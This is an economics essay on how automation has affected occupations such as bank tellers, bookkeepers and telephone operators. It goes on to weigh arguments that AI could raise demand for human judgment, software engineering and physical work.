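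Those last three differences protect incomes more than jobs. Someone who lives on dividends or a government payment may be comfortable, but their labour could be as unwanted as a horse's. Ownership is also very unequal. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest one per cent held 48 per cent of the world's wealth in 2014. Their model for wider ownership is Alaska, which pays residents a dividend from its oil fund ($1,884 each in 2014).

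A newer reply, *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026), argues that a complete collapse would require every purchase to contain no human work at any stage, from design to delivery. If AI took over 85 per cent of spending and people did 30 per cent of the work, by value, in the rest, labour would still receive 4.5 per cent of all spending (0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045).

That is a very demanding definition of collapse. The number of American horses never fell to zero either: about 3 million remained in 1960. If labour now gets about 60 per cent of income, a fall to 4.5 per cent would cut its share by more than nine-tenths. Total pay would hold up only if the economy became about 13 times as large. Albrecht says pay can rise while labour's share falls if the economy grows fast enough, but the calculation doesn't show that the economy will grow that fast.

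### Bank tellers

The first American cash machine opened in 1969. Cash machines made it cheaper to hand out cash, a large part of a teller's job. According to Bessen's figures, cited in Econlife (2015), the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Conversable Economist (2015) describes the spread of branches as one of two changes Bessen used to explain why teller numbers held up.

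The number of tellers grew by only 5 per cent in 17 years, while the US population grew by about a fifth. Legislators also relaxed the rules on where banks could open branches, so cheaper branches were not the only reason for the expansion. These figures show that teller jobs could survive the automation of one of their main tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that cash machines created teller jobs.

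The growth in teller jobs looks stronger over a longer period. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. Much of that growth probably came before cash machines were common, since Bessen's count was already 500,000 in 1985, when there were only 60,000 machines.

Then customers began to deposit cheques and transfer money on their phones. The number of branches peaked in 2010 at more than 90,000 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023, according to the Richmond Fed. Official figures show 502,700 tellers in 2016, and Arizona State University gives 335,245 for 2025. These counts may not be exactly comparable, but they suggest that over two-fifths of teller jobs have disappeared since 2010. The number of branches fell by a little over a fifth, so each remaining branch probably has fewer tellers too.

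Many economists and bloggers still tell only the part of this history in which bank tellers keep their jobs. In a March 2026 essay, "Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did", David Oks mentions Acemoglu and Autor among the economists who have told it. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily reprints, he calls this version "only the first half of the story". Cash machines did one of the tellers' tasks and made branches cheaper to run. Banking apps gave customers less reason to visit a branch, which reduced demand for the tellers' remaining tasks even when the apps didn't automate them.

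Tellers' median pay was $43,030 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau expects their number to fall by another 13 per cent by 2035, while Arizona State University projects a 9 per cent fall. Either decline could happen without many dismissals. The Bureau expects about 26,800 vacancies a year, all to replace people who leave, so banks could make the whole 13 per cent reduction by not replacing roughly one in seven leavers. That would be far easier on existing staff than what the weavers went through, but it would leave fewer openings for people without a degree.

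### What made the work last

| What became cheap | Work that grew or held up | From first machine to decline | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning yarn | Handloom weaving | about 50 years (1780–1831) | Power looms |
| Cleaning cotton | Picking by hand | about 150 years (1793–1940s) | Mechanical pickers |
| Long-distance transport | Short-haul horse transport | about 80 years (1830–1910s) | Motor vehicles |
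| Handing out cash | Bank tellers' other tasks | about 40 years (1969–2010) | Online and phone banking |

The dates are approximate, and they measure how long it took for the amount of work to fall. Pay can fall much sooner, as it did for the weavers, whose prosperity ended within about twenty years.

In all four cases, the complementary work lasted until a separate invention was good enough and cheap enough to replace it. Improving the original machine was not enough, because a faster spinning mule still could not weave and a better locomotive could not deliver a parcel to a door. People who argue that AI will automate its own complements are claiming that the wait for a separate invention will largely disappear.

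How long complementary work took to automate depended on how hard the problem was and how much engineers could borrow from existing technology. Weaving was comparatively easy. The power loom could use the same factories and sources of power as the spinning machines, and from 1785 inventors had a patented design to improve. Cotton picking was much harder. Neither the cotton gin nor the spinning mule solved the problem of removing ripe cotton from a plant in a field, and nearly a century passed between the first patents for mechanical pickers and their widespread use.

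Horses kept their local work because steam engines were too heavy and cumbersome for most streets and farms. Carmakers solved that problem with the internal combustion engine, but farmers had to wait for more versatile tractors to replace their horses. Bank tellers had less warning. Watching cash machines would not have alerted them to smartphones, which phone companies developed for other purposes. Once customers owned smartphones, banks only had to write the banking software.

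Strong demand did not protect the work from automation. If anything, it raised the reward for automating it, as it did for looms. Low pay could delay automation, because a machine has to cost less than the people it replaces. This may be one reason so many handloom weavers were still working in the 1830s and cotton growers went so long without a mechanical picker.

These four cases are a poor guide to how often complementary work disappears, because it disappeared or shrank in all of them. But how long the work lasted matters to anyone choosing an occupation. Someone who became a handloom weaver at 15 in 1790 had about ten good years, and was 56 when the number of weavers began to fall.

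## Earlier technologies that made mental work cheap

AI makes mental work cheaper, whereas spinning mules, tractors and solar factories made goods or physical effort cheaper. Its closest precedents are therefore the technologies that took over mental work: calculators and computers, programming tools, spreadsheets and automatic telephone exchanges. The evidence is best for telephone exchanges, because two economists traced what happened to thousands of operators after automation.

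### Arithmetic

Until the late nineteenth century, people did almost all calculation by hand. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates that manufacturers had made about 700 calculating machines by 1880, and made 780,000 between 1911 and 1920. In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company reported that a clerk needed nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with one of its machines.

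Clerks used adding machines themselves, so the machines directly reduced the labour each sum took. An office needed six times as much adding to keep the same clerks busy at it. But adding was only part of a clerk's job, and office work grew strongly while the machines spread. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that the share of American women working outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20 per cent in 1900 to nearly 50 per cent by 1950. Typewriters, telephones and the growth of large companies also created office work, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from cheaper arithmetic.

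For decades, calculating machines were only modestly better than people. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120. Nordhaus dates the major change to about 1944, when electronic computing began. The table shows the cost, in working time at each period's wages, of arithmetic that would take one person 278 hours by hand.

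| Period | Cost in working time |
|---|---|
| By hand | 278 hours |
| Late nineteenth century | 53 hours |
| 1900–1939 | 31 hours |
| 1940s | 3.2 hours |
| 1950s | 4 minutes |
| 1960s | 10 seconds |
| 1970s | 0.14 seconds |

The figures before 1945 are rough, since estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. The later trend is clear, and *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost of computation has kept falling, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

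Before electronic machines, a "computer" was usually a person. Observatories, armies and aircraft laboratories employed people, many of them women, to work through long calculations with pencils or desk calculators. An electronic computer did the whole calculation without them, so growing demand for calculation could not save their jobs. Cheaper calculation did create work for the engineers who decided what to calculate and the people who programmed the machines, because their work complemented it.

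Some human computers became programmers. Six women who had calculated artillery tables for the US Army became the first programmers of ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Dorothy Vaughan, who supervised a group of Black women computers at a government aeronautics laboratory in Virginia, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to colleagues. These women are famous because they did well, so their careers are weak evidence of what happened to other human computers. There seem to be no good figures on how many others became programmers.

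### Programming before AI

ENIAC's programmers set switches and plugged in cables. Later programmers wrote long lists of numerical instructions, which differed between kinds of machine. Fortran, which Nordhaus dates to 1954, let them write something close to ordinary algebra, and a program called a compiler translated it into the machine's instructions. Programmers still had to decide what the software should do, break the problem into exact steps and find the causes of errors.

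Better programming tools let the same people produce more software in a day. DeLong calls programming a Jevons story "so far" because each new set of tools made useful software cheaper, more things became worth building, and demand for programmers kept rising. The United States had a few dozen programmers in the mid-1940s and has well over a million now.

Better tools were not the only cause of the growth in programming jobs. Nordhaus's figures imply that computing power became about 250 million times cheaper between the 1960s and the early 2000s. Cheap computers increase demand for software even if programmers work no faster, just as cheap solar panels increase demand for installers. Programming therefore felt both a direct effect from better tools and a complement effect from cheaper computers, and we can't tell from the number of programmers how much each contributed. Someone who expects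 AI coding tools to create programming jobs because compilers did is relying on the direct effect alone.

Compilers were unusual in that they often benefited the same people whose work they automated. A programmer who no longer had to write numerical instructions could spend the time on the rest of the program. But that programmer had to learn Fortran, and later perhaps C and JavaScript. DeLong points out that all of this is called programming. An occupation can therefore grow for decades while the skills that once qualified people for it lose their value, and the total number of programmers does not show how many of the earlier ones learned the new skills.

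### Spreadsheets and bookkeepers

The first electronic spreadsheet for personal computers went on sale in 1979. When a user changed one figure, the software recalculated every total that depended on it, which had taken a clerk hours with a pencil and an eraser. Swipe File's *The Spreadsheet Apocalypse Graph* reproduces a popular chart in which the number of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks falls after spreadsheets arrive, while the number of other jobs rises by more. People often use the chart to argue that AI will also create more jobs than it eliminates.

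In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) used census data to compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who keep track of stock. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. The study's pay figures are adjusted for inflation.

| United States | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1,620,000 | 1,110,000 | −32% |
| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
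| Stock and inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1,480,000 | +175% |
| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to whether software took over the inexpert or the expert tasks in a job. In accounts offices, it took over much of the recording and reconciling, leaving clerks with problems that required more training. In stockrooms, it took over pricing and record-keeping, leaving workers with counting, weighing and shelving.

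To test this more widely, the researchers compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more specialised if its description used words that were rarer and more specific to one field. Across 303 occupations, losing relatively simple tasks was associated with higher pay and lower employment, while losing expert tasks was associated with lower pay and higher employment. Separately from this effect, occupations whose total number of tasks fell tended to employ fewer people.

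This doesn't prove that a shortage of qualified people caused the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that demand for an occupation's output is elastic, but they accept that clerks may instead have become so productive that they saturated the demand for bookkeeping. The 39 per cent rise also doesn't mean that a typical clerk from 1980 got a large raise. If the lowest-paid clerks left and employers did not replace them, average pay would rise even if nobody who stayed earned more.

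The clerks who left did not necessarily become accountants. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, accountants typically need a bachelor's degree, while clerks typically need some college education but no degree. Median pay in 2025 was $83,680 for accountants and $50,670 for clerks. Some clerks do become accountants after further study. But an economy can gain as many accountants as it loses clerks even if new graduates take the accounting jobs and the clerks end up out of work.

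Changes in job titles also make the totals harder to interpret. Strategic Finance's *The Looming Bookkeeper Shortage* reports that one official category includes bookkeepers and accounts receivable clerks, while the other includes cost accountants and tax accountants. The Bureau expects clerks to do more analysis and advising as software takes over data entry. If an employer changes such a clerk's title to accountant, the clerk total falls and the accountant total rises, even though no one has been hired or laid off.

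The Bureau counted 1,532,400 clerks' jobs in 2025. Autor and Thompson used surveys of people instead, and someone who keeps the books for two companies may have two jobs, so the Bureau's count does not mean that the occupation has recovered since 2018. The Bureau expects the number to fall by 6 per cent by 2035 because of automation.

Europe has had the same software, but employment of accounting clerks there has held fairly steady, at least recently. Cedefop's *Accounting clerks* (2023), from the European Union's agency for vocational training, reports that employment in this group has been fairly stable since 2012 and was about 6 million in 2022. Its category is broader and includes payroll and mortgage clerks. The data also start more than thirty years after the first spreadsheets, so they would miss any earlier decline.

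For financial analysts and managers, the spreadsheet was the complement case. They could test a hundred versions of a budget where they had once tested two, which made it more valuable to know which versions were worth testing. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, call this skill "opportunity judgment" and model it as a series of improvements. In each round a worker spots something to improve with probability g, and the improvement is worth M after the cost of making it. The work ends the first time the worker spots nothing. The expected value of the whole process is

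g × M ÷ (1 − g).

If M is 1, a worker with a g of 0.5 produces a value of 1, and a worker with a g of 0.9 produces 9. If software doubles M, the first gains 1 and the second gains 9. The software widens the gap because it replaces skill at carrying out calculations and makes skill at choosing them more valuable. A bookkeeper whose main strength was quick, accurate arithmetic could lose from the same software that made an analyst more valuable.

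### Telephone operators

Early telephones had no dials. A caller spoke to an operator, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By 1920 AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half its workforce. Nearly all were women, and most were young, white and American-born. Among this group, about 4 per cent of those with jobs were operators at any one time, and perhaps 14 per cent of those born around 1900 did the job at some point.

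Between 1920 and 1940, exchanges serving more than half the American telephone network switched to dials. Machines then connected local calls, and callers took over part of the work by dialling the number themselves. Operators still handled long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies.

In smaller cities the company usually converted every telephone at once, in a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates in AT&T's archives and local newspapers. They then used censuses from 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 cities that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not, all with populations of up to 100,000 in 1920. They allowed for city size, the main influence on when a city switched. Some of the timing looks arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, 15 years before Lowell, a similar town ten miles away.

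The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as it switched. The women who already had these jobs were hard to trace because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find about 27,000 of them in the next census, ten years later, and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

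Telephone operators from cities that switched to the new equipment were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a reduction of about a third. Those over 25 fared worst and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those they would otherwise have reached. The pay estimate uses typical pay for each occupation, so it misses any pay cut within an occupation. Very few of the displaced women found other work in the telephone industry, and the technicians who maintained the new equipment were nearly all men.

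A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many of them had been unemployed in between and now earned less. The other 27 apparently had no job, though some may not have wanted one.

Women who reached working age after the switch fared much better. The share of young women with jobs barely changed. Among those working, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. Women in their early twenties tended to take office jobs at similar pay, and teenagers tended to take lower-paid restaurant jobs.

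This finding is less certain than it sounds. Operators were such a small share of all young women that even a total loss of their work would have lowered the employment rate by only 0.66 points. The rate rose by an estimated 0.03 points, but the margin of error is wide enough that the usual statistical standard does not quite rule out a fall of 0.66. The growth in specific occupations makes full recovery more plausible. The wage data are weaker still and could miss a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

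Cheaper telephone calls did not create the replacement jobs. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after installing dials, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. So neither the direct case nor the complement case explains why employment held up. The extra typists and secretaries worked mostly in local industries that had not employed any before. For instance, a doctor might have hired a stenographer to take notes on patients once the telephone company stopped competing for the same young women.

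That kind of recovery depended on other employers hiring. Employment did fall after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities, where employers mostly wanted men.

### An occupation's total and its members

The national figures conceal most of what happened to operators.

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Young, white, American-born women among them | Switchboard operators in other industries |
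|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 52,000 | 2,400 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 92,000 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 108,000 | 22,800 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 42,000 | 41,200 |

In 1930 a third of AT&T's telephones had dials, yet the country had more operators than in any earlier census, because the network was still growing in places where telephones had no dials. Even in 1940 the telephone industry employed more operators than in 1920, but these totals did not show the loss of jobs among young women. The remaining work called for experience, so older women did most of it, and the number of young women working as operators had fallen by 61 per cent in ten years.

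How much workers are harmed when their occupation shrinks depends largely on whether jobs disappear faster than people would have left anyway. The number of accounting clerks fell by about one per cent a year between 1980 and 2018, while the Bureau's current projections imply that about 10 per cent leave the occupation each year. If turnover was similar in the past, most of the decline could have happened without dismissals, as with bank tellers.

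Operators had much higher turnover, up to 40 per cent a year according to AT&T's memos, but when a city switched to dial telephones, most of the local work disappeared at once. Each exchange took two or three years to prepare, and with 40 per cent leaving each year, only about a fifth of the original staff would still have been there after three years. The company could therefore fill many of the gaps with temporary workers and dismiss relatively few long-serving ones. Those few were the women who had treated the job as a career, and they were harmed most.

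Automatic telephone switching spread slowly across the country. Inventors had developed it by the early 1890s, but AT&T began to recommend it only in 1917, and the last exchange switched in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) attributes much of the delay to switching being tied to nearly everything else the company did. The delay gave operators in other cities years of warning and gave young women time to choose other work. Workers would have neither the warning nor the time if a technology arrived everywhere at once.

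### What the machines left to people

Each of these technologies did a narrow kind of mental work, and only after someone had specified exactly what was needed. An adding machine added whatever figures the clerk entered, even if they came from the wrong page. A compiler translated a badly designed program as accurately as a good one. People still chose the problem, interpreted the answer and dealt with customers and colleagues.

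Because of that narrowness, displaced workers could also move into other mental work that the new machines could not do. Some human computers became programmers, since the machine that did their arithmetic could not write its own instructions. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators could still find work typing letters, which a telephone exchange could not do. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish generative AI from earlier computers here because it supplies some of the judgment about what to improve and what action to take.

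For several decades, workers displaced by machines could find office jobs, but later machines took over some of that work too. The Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work* (2022) reports that the United States lost more than 2 million office support jobs between 2016 and 2021, with the largest declines among secretaries and financial clerks. The pandemic accounts for some of that loss. Still, a woman who became a secretary in the 1930s, when her city switched to dial telephones, could have spent her whole career in secretarial work.

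## The case that AI will raise demand for human work

Calculators, compilers and telephone exchanges took over narrow kinds of mental work and left people to decide what needed doing. The case that AI will raise demand for human work depends on people keeping that role or finding others like it. It has four premises: human judgment becomes more valuable as AI gets cheaper, most jobs contain tasks that AI can't do, physical and in-person work will grow alongside cheap mental work, and companies and governments can choose AI that helps workers. One of these may be enough for a given occupation, provided that demand for what it produces also grows sufficiently.

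### Two kinds of judgment

AI makes it cheaper to predict what will happen and to carry out a decision, so good judgment should be worth more. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something is worth starting or improving, and it made analysts with spreadsheets more valuable. Payoff judgment is the ability to choose the right action in a given situation, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a diagnosis.

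AI that improves diagnosis is worth more to a doctor with better payoff judgment, meaning one who knows how to treat more conditions. Suppose the right treatment is worth 10, the wrong one does harm worth 5, and doing nothing is worth 0. If a doctor's diagnoses are right 70 per cent of the time, treating a patient is worth 5.5 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5). If AI raises accuracy to 90 per cent, the average rises to 8.5, a gain of 3 per patient treated. A doctor who knows a treatment for 90 per cent of conditions, and does nothing for the rest, therefore gains an average of 2.7 per patient from the AI, while one who knows a treatment for only 30 per cent gains 0.9.

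But AI also gives people a reason to try less hard. Suppose both doctors accept the AI's answer without examining patients closely, which saves each effort worth 1 but lowers accuracy from 70 to 65 per cent. Allowing for the harm from worse diagnoses, the doctor with better judgment gains about 0.3 per patient and the other gains about 0.8. Agrawal and colleagues therefore find that payoff judgment complements AI only if results improve even after people reduce their effort. In their model, only opportunity judgment always complements AI, because every opportunity is worth more when it is easier to act on.

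Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment at a university debating competition, where organisers gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved their credibility, rhetoric and refutation. The researchers suggest that clarity depends on execution, which the tool replaced, while the other qualities depend on judgment, which it made more useful. In their model, a modest tool narrows the gap between workers and a better one widens it again, so the model is consistent with other studies finding that AI mostly helps the least skilled workers.

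The model describes what one worker can produce, but not how many workers employers would want. A company that finds good judgment more valuable might hire more people who have it, or it might let its two best managers make all the decisions.

The result for opportunity judgment also assumes that AI doesn't change a worker's chance of spotting an improvement. In the earlier spreadsheet example, a worker who spotted 90 per cent of improvements produced nine times as much as one who spotted half. If AI could spot 90 per cent of them for anyone who used it, both workers would produce the same amount, and an employer would have no reason to pay more for the one with better judgment.

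### How good AI is at judgment

People often call this kind of judgment "taste". According to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), some AI optimists and critics agree that taste is uniquely human and impossible to teach a machine. Researchers have since begun to measure taste, mostly in scientific work.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding program runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding program, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

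Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts, so it needed about 43 per cent as much computing to reach the same score. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus was probably more efficient, though it is uncertain by how much. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's. Measured by the computing needed, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by their final scores, however, the models have followed an older, slower trend, doubling about every 15 months.

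This is strong evidence against the idea that judgment is safe from AI, but TasteVal gives the AI models a problem to work on, and someone still has to choose that problem. Agrawal and colleagues' full model separates the chance of spotting a first opportunity from the chance of spotting later improvements, and TasteVal is closer to a test of the second. If AI made everyone equally good at spotting improvements, a person who found a worthwhile problem 90 per cent of the time would still produce three times as much as one who found it 30 per cent of the time.

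AI seems weaker at choosing problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This test measures how well AI anticipates what researchers will do, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

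Judgment of this kind is hard to measure because experts often disagree about what a good idea is. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of research proposals written by Claude. The correct answer for each pair is the proposal that experienced AI safety researchers preferred, but Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with these answers only 77 per cent of the time.

People still seem better than AI at choosing problems, but the comparison so far is with researchers, who do this for a living. Most office workers exercise more ordinary judgment, such as deciding which supplier to use or which complaint to answer first. To replace one of them, AI only needs to judge as well as that worker. Even then, people could keep some work through comparative advantage, by doing the tasks where AI's lead is smallest, though perhaps for low pay.

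### A job with four tasks

AI may also create demand for people because it can do most of a job but not all of it. Autor argued in 2015 that when machines make some steps in a process cheaper or more reliable, "this increases the value of the remaining human links" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) turns this idea into a model. An O-ring is the type of rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the name for production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. Gans and Goldfarb multiply the quality of each task to get a job's output, so one task done very badly brings output close to zero however good the others are. Because the worker has a fixed amount of time, when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them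 better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Suppose a job has four tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. The worker has eight hours, and each hour spent on a task adds 0.5 to its quality. With two hours per task, each task has a quality of 1, and so output is 1. If a machine does one of the tasks with a quality of 1, the worker can spend 2 hours 40 minutes on each of the other three, which raises their quality to 1.33 and output to 2.37. Even a machine that did the task half as well, with a quality of 0.5, would raise output to 1.19.

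If machines do three of the tasks, the worker can spend the whole day on the fourth and reach a quality of 4. The table shows what happens as the machines improve, ignoring their cost.

| Quality of the machines | Output with a worker on the fourth task | Output with machines doing everything | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

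At first, better machines make the worker much more valuable. But once a machine can do the fourth task as well as a person who spends all day on it, the worker adds nothing. Dwarkesh Patel describes the same pattern when he speculates about pay for the last one per cent of a job.

The focus mechanism works only where extra time improves the result. A lawyer can use spare hours to prepare for a negotiation, but a cashier can't use them to take payments better. Automating a task in a job like the cashier's reduces the hours of human work each customer needs.

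Even where workers become more valuable by focusing on the tasks that remain, employers may want fewer of them. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers might instead have less legal work to do. If each case takes a tenth of the hours, a law firm needs ten times as many cases to keep its lawyers busy, unless they spend longer on the part that remains.

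Researchers often estimate how "exposed" an occupation is by adding up the tasks AI could do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such measures exaggerate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. The example suggests that these measures can also understate the risk. A worker whose job is three-quarters automated may be at their peak earning power or about to lose the job, depending on how close AI is to doing the last quarter.

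### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, apply a similar argument to software. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing the plan (designing the software and writing code), and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. AI has greatly reduced the time execution takes. But people still have to decide and deliver, and doing either well requires a deep understanding of the software and the business that uses it.

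According to Narayanan and Kapoor, writing code was never the bottleneck. They cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time coding, depending on the study. If coding took no time, a developer who had spent 9 per cent of the day on it could produce 10 per cent more, but one who had spent 61 per cent could produce more than two and a half times as much.

Better evidence comes from how programmers use AI now. In a collection of shared coding sessions, open-source developers kept only 44 per cent of the code that AI wrote, and asked it to help them understand existing code more often than to write new code. When developers let AI work with little supervision, its code introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. These developers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. Studies of software releases also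 suggest that people remain a constraint.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the human part of the work to last even if AI improves. They argue that once AI can make a decision, every company can buy it, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage. Companies then compete through harder decisions, which people make. The two see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex. They also think societies can choose, through law and professional norms, to hold people responsible for what AI does. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

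They also expect demand for software to be highly elastic. Farm employment collapsed partly because people can eat only so much, but a modern car alone contains about 100 million lines of code. If software gets cheaper and AI remains a poor substitute for engineers, e is larger than S, and companies need more engineers. AI that writes code is then the cheap input, and deciding and delivering are the complementary work.

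The argument is persuasive about current AI but weaker about later systems. Companies will keep paying people to make the harder decisions only if people make them better than AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that much of today's checking is necessary because AI makes mistakes. More reliable AI would reduce that work.

If checking were no longer needed, the law could still require a responsible person. But it might not require many, because one person could oversee much more work, just as a crane operator lifts far more than a gang of labourers could. Employment would then depend almost entirely on how much more software customers wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also gives little reason to think that jobs consisting only of execution are safe. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts programmers separately from software engineers, and programming, which is mostly execution,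 has been shrinking and pays much less than software engineering.

### How long a bottleneck lasts

A bottleneck protects workers only while it lasts, as happened with the handloom weavers, and it gives employers a reason to remove it. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Alex Imas's newsletter, explains that a firm gains the most by automating the last human task in a job.

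Suppose automating any one task costs 10 million dollars, and a firm has 200 employees who each cost 100,000 dollars a year. If their job consists of twenty tasks that take equal time, automating one frees a twentieth of their hours, worth 1 million dollars a year, and pays for itself in ten years. If only one task is left, automating it saves the whole wage bill of 20 million dollars a year and pays for itself in six months. A job with few tasks is therefore more vulnerable than a varied one, even if AI can do the same share of both.

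A human task in the middle of an automated process may be less secure than it looks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that AI tends to perform steps in chains, and is more likely to perform a step if it already performs the one next to it. This may be because neighbouring steps are similar. But handing work to a person and back takes time, and in their model a firm may give AI a step that a person would do comparatively well, because the step fits into a chain.

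*Workflows and Automation* notes that doing one task often makes people better at related ones. An accountant who reads invoices learns what a suspicious one looks like, so the firm may let the accountant keep reading some of them even after AI could do it. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little to output, while automating the rest adds more, because nobody needs the practice any longer. If such groups of tasks are common, small effects in the early years of AI are a poor guide to later ones.

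### Physical and in-person work

AI on a computer can't fit a kitchen or help a patient out of bed. If AI makes planning, design and paperwork cheap, people may buy more of the physical work that goes with them, as they did when solar panels became cheap. *Artificial Intelligence and work* raises a similar possibility for service jobs connected to automated factories.

If office work accounts for 20 per cent of the cost of extending a house, and AI halves the price of that work, the extension becomes 10 per cent cheaper. If e is 1.5 and each extension takes the same building work as before, builders get about 17 per cent more work. Even if the office work became free, they would get only about 40 per cent more, because the rest of the bill would not change. The gain is larger in projects that involve a lot of design and administration, and close to zero in jobs such as unblocking drains.

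Builders' pay might rise by less than this suggests, or fall, if displaced office workers retrain and compete with them. Spinners who moved into handloom weaving held down weavers' pay in the same way. Long apprenticeships and licences would slow the entry of new workers into some trades, such as electrical work. Caring and teaching jobs have some further protection, since many customers want to deal with a person.

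Physical jobs differ in how exposed they are to AI, though. The essay in Imas's newsletter argues that people should worry more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and on long routes the job is mainly driving. If a machine can drive reliably, the driver has few other tasks to spend time on. A consultant, by contrast, does research, prepares presentations and persuades clients, and can spend more time on one of these tasks when AI takes over another.

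### What robots can do now

Machines are already taking over some of this work. According to the essay in Imas's newsletter, Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics run self-driving trucks on a few routes, partly as trials and partly as a commercial service. Some highly automated warehouses abroad run around the clock with very few people.

Long-haul trucking and automated warehouses are easier settings for a machine than most places where people work. A long-haul truck spends most of its time on motorways, and companies design these warehouses for machines from the start. Success there is weaker evidence that machines could work in a cramped bathroom or a hospital ward.

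Whether the same kind of AI can do both office work and physical work matters more for the argument. Language models can draft contracts, and engineers already use them to plan robots' actions and write the code that controls robots. Handloom weaving, cotton picking and short-haul horse transport lasted for decades because replacing each one required a separate invention. If improvements in general-purpose AI also make robots more capable, automating physical work may not require a separate invention. It should still take longer than automating office work, because companies can copy software almost instantly but have to build, buy and maintain every robot.

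### AI that helps workers

The final premise is that people can influence how AI affects jobs. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Its examples include AI tools for teachers, electricians' assistants and patent examiners.

They argue that AI is often better suited to working with people than to replacing them. A machine that works alone has to be almost perfect, since nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invented numbers or a surgical robot that stopped halfway through an operation. A tool that helps an expert can have many more faults and still be useful. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor make a diagnosis but can't make one itself. AI can also extend expertise to people with less training, which might allow an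 electrician's assistant to take on harder repairs.

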